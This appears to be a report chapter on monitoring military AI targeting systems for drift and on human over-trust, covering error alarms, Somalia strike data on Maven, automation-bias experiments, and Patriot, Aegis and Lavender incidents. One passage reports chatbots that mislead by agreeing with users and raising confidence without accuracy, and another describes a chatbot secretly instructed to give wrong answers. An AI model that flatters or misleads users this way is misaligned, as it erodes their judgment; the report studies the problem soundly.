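Drift is a change in a system's inputs, or in what those inputs mean, that makes earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. Input changes can range from a dirty lens to a new theatre of war. Developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The detection accuracy of its first models was sometimes below 10% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to a figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

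Testers usually look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the data used to train and test the model. They might find snow in 40% of this month's images but in only 2% of the test images. This comparison is quick and cheap because nobody has to identify the objects in the images. But it does not show whether the system is making more errors, since some detectors work well in snow. To find out, testers need to check the system's outputs on snowy images against ground truth.

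A change in what an image means is harder to notice than a change in the images themselves. Suppose a model flags 100 white pickup trucks a week as rocket carriers, and in spring 80 of them are. The fighters using the trucks learn that they attract attacks and sell most of them to farmers, so by summer only 20 of the 100 carry rockets. The trucks look the same and the model flags them with the same confidence, but its predictive value has fallen from 80% to 20%. A monitor that compares images would find no difference. Testers can discover the change only by finding out what some of the summer trucks were carrying.

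The usual method therefore misses a kind of drift that an enemy has good reason to cause. The Department of Defense lists enemy responses to American tactics among the causes of drift.

### An alarm for rising errors

Once testers have checked some outputs against ground truth, they need to tell a real rise in errors from chance. One method is the cumulative sum, which factories have long used for quality control. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct output.

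Suppose a system normally makes errors in 5% of cases, and testers want to know if the rate rises to 10%. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds the logarithm of 2 to the score. A correct output is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts a little:

error: add ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693

correct output: add ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Without this floor, a long period of good performance would build up a large negative score, which later errors would have to cancel before the alarm could sound. Testers raise the alarm when the score reaches 4. A single error raises the score from zero to 0.693, and 13 correct outputs bring it back to zero. Six errors in a row would set off the alarm.

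While the error rate is 5%, the score tends to fall. After the rate has risen to 10%, the average change per checked case is:

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.0207

Dividing 4 by 0.0207 gives 193, so the alarm takes about 200 checked cases on average. This is a rough estimate, because the floor at zero tends to shorten the wait and luck can lengthen it considerably. If people check only one output in ten, the system will have produced about 2,000 outputs by then, with about 200 errors, 100 more than at the old rate.

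Lowering the alarm level gives testers an earlier warning but also more false alarms. At a level of 4, a system whose error rate has stayed at 5% sets off a false alarm about once in 4,000 checked cases. At a level of 3, the delay in detecting a real rise falls to about 150 cases, but false alarms become about three times as frequent. The method also detects small changes poorly. The score tends to climb only if the error rate is above about 7.2%, so a rise from 5% to 7% could go unnoticed for a long time.

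Analysts have to check a random sample of all the outputs. If they check only what a detector flags, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the detector missed 10 launchers among 9,712 unflagged objects, so analysts would have to check nearly 1,000 of those, on average, to find one miss. The cases must also be independent, or six video frames of one misidentified truck could set off the alarm.

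### Separate alarms for each group

An alarm set on the overall error rate can miss a problem that affects only a small group. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 5% of them about people from one minority, and its error rate for that minority doubles from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.25%, far too little for the alarm to detect reliably.

Testers can keep a separate score for each group, but cases from small groups accumulate slowly. If a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and people check one in ten, only five of the 100 they check each day might concern a minority group. An alarm that needs 200 checked cases to detect a rise in errors would then take about 40 days for the minority, compared with two days for a similar rise across the whole population. If the minority's error rate had doubled, the system would make about 200 errors about the group in those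 40 days instead of 100.

Checking every output about the minority would cut the delay to about four days and raise the daily workload from 100 checks to 145. Testers would have to know which outputs concern the minority before choosing the sample, which is fairly easy if the groups are defined by region or camera site but much harder if they are defined by religion. If testers keep scores for overlapping groups, such as those based on sex, age and region, each checked person counts towards three scores, and false alarms become about three times as frequent.

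### Ground truth in war

These alarms work only if somebody finds out which outputs were wrong. After a strike, a force often has to judge the result from aerial video, which may show a destroyed truck without showing who was in it.

After an American strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. A military investigator later found that the dead included a woman and a child, according to the Mail & Guardian. The investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting. The Intercept made the investigation file public only in 2023 (Pulitzer Center, 2023). A monitoring system that treated the first announcement as ground truth would have recorded the strike as correct.

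Records of the men who die in strikes may also be wrong. The Intercept (2019) obtained an AFRICOM document suggesting that the command may have been counting all men of military age as combatants. If so, a system that mistook male civilians for fighters would look accurate when checked against those records. The document also showed that AFRICOM had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible.

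Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five deaths. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and may attribute some deaths to the wrong country. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* notes that several countries' strikes in Somalia are hard to tell apart. Even so, the official count is probably far too low, especially since AFRICOM has sometimes acknowledged harm it had at first denied.

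Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. AFRICOM confirmed that it struck the Jamaame area of southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025, but concluded that the evidence linking the strikes to 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths did not meet the standard of "more likely than not". It did not say whether it had interviewed survivors, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The Guardian had collected photographs, video, witness statements and X-rays of injured children, and reported that the attack killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"). A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 deaths, but its count covered the following three days and included deaths from ground fighting as well as air strikes.

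Monitoring should not treat a finding of "not established" as "no error". Suppose investigators examine 100 strikes and find that 70 hit the right target and 5 hit the wrong one, but cannot resolve the other 25. The error rate is between 5% and 30%, but software that counted the unresolved cases as correct would report 5%.

Under-recording can also keep an alarm from going off. Suppose investigators find only a quarter of a system's errors. When the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the recorded rate rises from 1.25% to 2.5%, so an alarm designed for the true rates would probably not go off. Testers could redesign it for the recorded rates, but it would then need about 800 checked cases instead of 200. The redesigned alarm would still fail if investigators became busier as errors increased and found a smaller share of them.

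A force can get better ground truth by thoroughly investigating a small random sample of outputs. It can also test a detector on its own vehicles, whose positions it knows, although this shows little about how well the detector recognises enemy vehicles or civilians.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes made with Maven to those made without it. Shabibi instead compared the two years before Maven reached an air base used by American special forces in Somalia with the two years after. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Airwars published the results on 18 November 2026, and The Intercept carried them as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

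The table shows the counts given by Bot Mutiny, with deaths per strike calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Recorded deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

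Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or made them more dangerous to civilians. Comparing Somalia with another war might have helped separate the causes, but Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month, so neither could serve as a comparison without Maven.

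Shabibi acknowledged that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role across many cases. The study's main conclusion was that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven made individual strikes more dangerous. Maven may still have contributed to the total by helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes.

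Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians. Its quoted statement did not address the figures, and the article included no reply from the Pentagon. The Pentagon could answer the question much better by using its own records to compare strikes that began with a Maven detection against other strikes in the same area under the same rules.

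### Testing each update

When monitoring reveals a problem, engineers often retrain the model. Testers then need to know whether the new version is better and whether it has new faults. They can run both versions on the same fixed test set and compare the answers one by one.

Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 images wrong. The new version corrects 40 of these errors but makes 30 new ones, so it gets 90 wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, but an improvement this small could easily be due to chance. The 30 new errors may matter more than the change in the rate. If in 25 of them the new version labels a bus as a missile launcher, the force should probably keep the old version, despite its higher error rate.

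Testers can use a fixed test set to check whether an update has damaged old abilities, but not to measure how the model handles enemy camouflage introduced after the set was made. The Department of Defense wants the independent test set, which developers never see, to grow to cover more of the conditions of use. Scores on a growing set are not directly comparable from one update to the next, so testers should also run the old version of the model on the new images.

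Much of this work can be automated. *Optimizing Defense AI with Simulation-Driven CI/CD* (Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the drone manufacturer General Atomics that tests each software component after a change and then runs the software through simulated missions. Dorn, Ulloa and colleagues estimated that automation could reduce the number of manual steps by 80% to 90%. That figure measures the labour saved, not the share of faults the tests would find. They also warned that differences between simulation and reality can hide important failures.

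The size of a change to the training data is a poor guide to the size of its effects. According to the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, even training on the same data twice may produce different models. A sensible minimum is to run the full automated test set after every update, however small, and to add live trials when the sensor, the mission or the type of model changes. A force that rents a chatbot also needs the supplier to tell it when the model changes, so that it knows when to rerun its tests.

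### Retraining during a war

The war in Ukraine, which an American commander called "our laboratory", shows why forces want fast updates. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces received a basic version of Maven, which had mixed results. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder the system.

If Russian crews start covering their vehicles with a new kind of netting, developers with fresh drone footage may be able to retrain a vehicle detector in days. Suppose the old version misses 40% of netted vehicles, and the new one misses 10 in a test of 100. That test is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version misses fewer than 17% of such vehicles. Waiting months for a full trial would leave soldiers with a detector known to be worse.

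However, a model that has learned to find vehicles under netting may also start to flag farm lorries under tarpaulins, and the test of 100 netted vehicles would not detect this. A quick test therefore has to include the civilian objects that the change is most likely to affect, even if testers have no time for much else.

Repeating the full reliability test is impractical if updates are frequent. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 failure-free trials, so weekly updates would require 15,548 a year. Monitoring the system in service can be too slow to replace these tests. If a system makes 1,000 outputs a week and people check one in ten, a monitoring alarm needs about two weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate, and by then developers would have replaced the faulty version. Testers can keep a running score across all versions to see whether the service is getting worse overall, but they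 may not be able to tell which update caused the problem.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that evaluators now have to draw conclusions about versions they have not tested. One way to limit the risk is to run a new version in the background alongside the old one and compare their outputs before anyone acts on the new version's. The department also suggests releasing a system in stages, starting with selected users or limited functions. A few days of this might be enough for a tool that suggests where analysts should look. An autonomous weapon needs much stronger evidence, because no analyst will check its choice of target before it attacks.

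### Deciding in advance when to act

Testers and commanders should agree on limits before a system enters service, because a unit that has come to depend on a tool will find reasons to keep using it. The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. It also requires testers to support measures such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version. The manual does not set the limits themselves, which have to depend on the mission. For a launcher detector, they might look like this:

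| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Many images are unlike the test data | Check extra images and require a second source for each flag |
| The error alarm sounds, overall or for one group | Retest, and restrict use in the affected conditions |
| Developers update the model or a sensor changes | Rerun the fixed test set and add recent images |
| A false flag contributes to an attack on civilians | Suspend that use during the investigation |
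| Testers confirm an error rate above the agreed maximum | Withdraw the system or return to an earlier version |

Restricting a system is often better than withdrawing it. If a detector has become unreliable only at dusk, analysts can keep using it at midday. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) refers to certifying systems for particular tasks, which would let a force cancel approval for one task and keep it for the others.

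Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the errors. If the enemy or the weather caused them, the earlier version will probably fail too, and may do worse. Before switching, testers should run the earlier version on recent images whose contents they have verified. If it also fails, the force has to rely on analysts or another sensor until engineers can correct the model. The force therefore needs to keep enough people who can do the work without the software.

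## How people come to over-trust a machine

Even operators who can do the work without the software may miss its errors, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

### Why people stop checking

Suppose a system's recommendations are right 98% of the time, and an operator needs a minute to check one against the original imagery. An operator who checks every recommendation finds an error about once every 50 minutes. The other 49 checks change nothing, so the operator starts to skip some. An operator who checks only one in five finds an error about once every 250 recommendations, so the system seems to have become more accurate. In war, people often can't find out whether a recommendation was right, so the missed errors may go unreported. The operator then checks even less and eventually misses a serious error.

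A more accurate machine can therefore bring less improvement than its test results suggest. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a wary operator catches nine in ten of its errors, uncaught errors make up 1% of its recommendations. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time but the operator now catches only four errors in ten, that share rises to 1.2%. These figures are invented, but experiments suggest a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-trust when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

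Some decline in checking is reasonable. The launcher detector described earlier left 9,712 objects unflagged, and only 10 of them were launchers. An unflagged object had about a 0.1% chance of being a launcher, compared with 1% before the detector ran, so an analyst was right to look at it less closely. The decline goes too far when people check less than the stakes justify. A one-minute check with a 2% chance of preventing an error is worthwhile if the error would waste more than 50 minutes of work, and mistakenly attacking a bus is incomparably worse than that. However, other people suffer the harm from an error that the operator could have spent a minute checking for.

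### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Overworked people also miss things without a machine, so an experiment has to separate the machine's effect from the effect of overload.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment that Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press buttons in response to 100 events in just over an hour. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Skitka warned these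 students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it did the same joystick work but missed an average of only 0.18, so overload cannot explain the difference. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

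Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the omissions but caused more errors elsewhere.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too heavily, which is hard to explain if over-trust is simply an exaggerated belief in the machine. Responsibility may be part of the explanation, because students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A force that only asks its operators how much they trust a system could therefore miss over-reliance.

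In a later experiment by Skitka, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The experiment compared 48 individuals with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. With so few crews, it could have missed a small benefit from the second person, but it gives little support to the idea that two operators will automatically catch what one would miss.

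In a 2010 synthesis of research on automation, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both kinds of error to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and they may look at information that contradicts it without taking it in. A heavy workload therefore causes some misses directly and also encourages people to leave the monitoring to the machine. Experts and novices both make these errors.

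### Measuring reliance

Two rates describe how people use advice: the share of wrong advice they follow and the share of right advice they reject. Overall accuracy can hide both. In a hypothetical test, two operators each receive 100 recommendations, half of them wrong, and accept or overrule each one. Each decision has only two possible answers, so overruling right advice always produces a wrong decision.

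| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Right advice rejected | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The operators are equally accurate but have opposite faults. Operator A overrules too seldom and operator B too often, so they need different training.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, separates an operator's sensitivity from their bias. Sensitivity is how well the operator tells wrong advice from right advice, and bias here means a general reluctance or readiness to overrule. H is the share of wrong advice that the operator overrules, and F is the share of right advice they overrule. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(90%) is 1.28. Shares equally far below 50% give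 the same values with a minus sign, so z(10%) is −1.28.

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Operator A has an H of 60% and an F of 10%, while operator B has an H of 90% and an F of 40%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.5, but A's bias is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. Telling both to "be more sceptical" would make B worse. Raising their sensitivity would help both, but that requires better information or a better understanding of how the machine fails.

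A test in which half the advice is wrong is also a poor guide to how operators will perform in service. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and that the operators accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the test. Operator A would make 885 correct decisions and operator B only 615, but A would follow 20 wrong recommendations and B only five. If following a wrong recommendation could kill civilians while rejecting a right one would only cause a delay, commanders might still prefer B.

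Testers can also record how often operators open the underlying image or report before deciding. A decline suggests that operators are checking less, but they may also open an image or report without examining it.

### Following random advice

In Skitka's experiment, the aid was usually right and students had time to get used to it. People can also over-trust a machine without that experience. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with simulated drone strikes in which people received random advice.

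In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, each for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random answer. Participants chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it was fallible. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

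| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants who changed their answers had been less confident in them than those who kept theirs. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

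The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants also had some reason to change their answers, because they could not know that the advice was random. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and someone that unsure could sensibly defer to a competent partner, but they were wrong to assume the robot was competent without evidence. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who rated it furthest above themselves were the most likely to defer to it. Operators who have never seen a system's test results may make the same assumption.

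### Knowing a little about AI

A larger experiment examined whether knowledge of AI protects people from over-trusting it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested.

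Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as participants' experience and knowledge of AI increased. Participants with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. This chance peaked at 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

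Knowledgeable people changed their answers less often, but this is weak evidence that they used the advice better. People could change an answer to follow either right or wrong advice, so those who changed less often may have rejected more of both. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The results still suggest that a force should not assume a short introduction to AI will make people more cautious.

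Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. If this holds for operators, telling them in general terms that a system has passed its tests will have little effect on how they use it.

### Chatbots that persuade and chatbots that agree

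A detector usually gives a label, but a chatbot can explain a wrong answer fluently. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied the effects of such explanations in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

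In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, called this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

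| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the harm, because some of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without help. People working alone gave wrong answers more than half the time. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with access to the chatbot scored about 51%, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly improved their results.

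People who used the chatbot reported 77% confidence in their answers, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In later experiments, time pressure changed people's accuracy, as did combining payment for correct answers with immediate feedback, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The higher confidence of chatbot users suggests that many did not know when it was wrong, although Defense One reported that they relied on it even when they knew.

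A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. A February 2026 paper from Princeton, quoted by Defense One, found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as showing people evidence that confirmed their views, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth." Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse contains missiles and asks a chatbot to assess the idea. If the chatbot lists heavy lorries and guards as supporting evidence but does not mention that food depots have them too, the analyst will become more certain without learning which kind of building it is.

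Testers who look only at disagreements between people and machines would miss this effect, because it produces none. To detect it, they would have to give people cases where the person's first guess is wrong, then compare chatbot users with non-users on confidence and accuracy. Asking a colleague may not help if the colleague uses the same chatbot. An Air Force Research Laboratory paper, also reported by Defense One, warned that language models can make their users think alike, so agreement between two analysts may be worth less than it seems.

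### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice that would have helped them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Earlier studies reviewed by Horowitz and Kahn found that people trust a machine less after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. In their own survey, participants who had done better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers. Confidence is useful if it reflects real skill, but it may lead a skilled analyst to ignore a machine that performs better.

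Giving up on a system after one error can lead an operator to make more errors overall. A system that is right 94% of the time has about a 71% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 recommendations, if its errors are independent. If an operator who is right 80% of the time stops using the system after seeing that mistake, the operator will make about 20 errors in every 100 decisions, compared with about six for someone who always followed the system. An operator who used the system but caught some of its errors would make fewer still.

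Kahn and colleagues reported that under-trust was much more common than over-trust. They ran the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. The civilians' figures were 45.1% and 9.0%.

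The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. The paper describes them as covering only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer had not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine. The experiment shows that cadets often kept their answers, but it doesn't show how often they rejected useful advice.

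### From students and volunteers to soldiers

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets did so in 8.3% of the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. Cadets also responded more to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still undergoing tests. The civilians' rate was between 11% and 12% in both cases.

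Kahn and colleagues suggested that West Point's education might explain the difference, but said they could not prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians before their training began. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, which is very different from choosing targets on a night shift.

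Other cadets were fairly easy to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises for three months. The cadets then faced an invented dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

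The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so these changes suggest that the advice influenced the cadets, but not necessarily that they over-trusted it. Some cadets might also have changed their minds because the researchers asked again, and the experiment had no comparison group that received no advice. Still, the experiment suggests that a robot's advice can influence people even after military training and long acquaintance with the robot.

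Experiments with students and volunteers show that people can over-trust a machine, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often soldiers do. Holbrook and colleagues said that their task did not resemble real military procedures and called for studies with military personnel. Real operators may have more expertise, better evidence and stronger reasons to be careful. They may also be exhausted, short of time or under orders to find more targets.

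The experiments may understate how readily operators stop checking a machine's advice. When half the advice is wrong, as in several of these studies, people have many chances to become suspicious. A fielded system may be right hundreds of times between errors, which gives an operator much more time to lose the habit of checking. Tossell's cadets worked with their advisers for months, but the experiment did not measure whether they would catch a factual error.

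## Over-trust in military operations

Unlike experimenters, investigators of a real incident see only one outcome, and they seldom learn how often the same crew had used the same machine well. But they can often reconstruct what the machine displayed, what information contradicted it and who could have noticed the contradiction.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software classifies each object largely by how it flies. Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

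An inquiry published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004 found that the software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that nobody had narrowed them to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a radio challenge with a friendly code, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other traffic in the area. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet because its flight path was changing. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

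On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard since the loss of the Tornado. When the software falsely reported a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. This crew had been more cautious than the first, but overlooked what the combination of settings would do.

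The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 review that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks. If the software had wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. An operator who had been taught only that Patriot was accurate would not have expected so many of its warnings to be false.

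More testing might not have helped much, because testers already knew about the problem. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that classification errors had appeared in most of the system's operational tests. Engineers did not adequately correct them in software upgrades, and the Army did not include them in operator training. Hawley also criticised the training for relying on routine drills, which taught crews to run the system but not to judge when it was wrong. Of the incidents here, this one best supports the claim that operators must be told about test results for those results to protect anyone.

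### Two Aegis cruisers

Scharre contrasted Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for warships. Aegis crews write rules that specify which objects the system may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out by itself, and they change the rules to suit the situation. In Scharre's account, they use automation to carry out their captain's decisions, whereas Patriot crews had tended to leave the decision to the machine. The contrast is plausible, but the two services also differ in their equipment, their missions and how long they keep people in a job, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

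Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported a fast, descending aircraft sending a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian code.

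The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under great stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. They thought an operator had left the transponder reader aimed at the airport, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings. The software also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. This may explain some of the false reports, and if so, the system's design contributed to the error even though its measurements were right.

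The crew's mistake was close to the opposite of over-trust, because they would probably have spared the airliner if they had believed the altitude readings. A course that taught them only to doubt the machine could have made them worse. Testing those displays with tired crews in a simulated battle might have exposed the problem, but tests of the radar alone would have shown no fault.

In a more recent case resembling the Patriot shootdowns, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 on 22 December 2024 during an attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship had identified the jet, which was set up to refuel other aircraft, as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that Link 16, the network through which ships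 and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Navy's investigation cited an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. This was over-trust in the information supplied to the ship, not in a recommendation. The failure also weakens the contrast between the two services, because the crew was using the system that Scharre had presented as the better example.

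### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

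The officers said the army had approved this use after checking several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. The other 10% included people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers because their communications resembled those of militants, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

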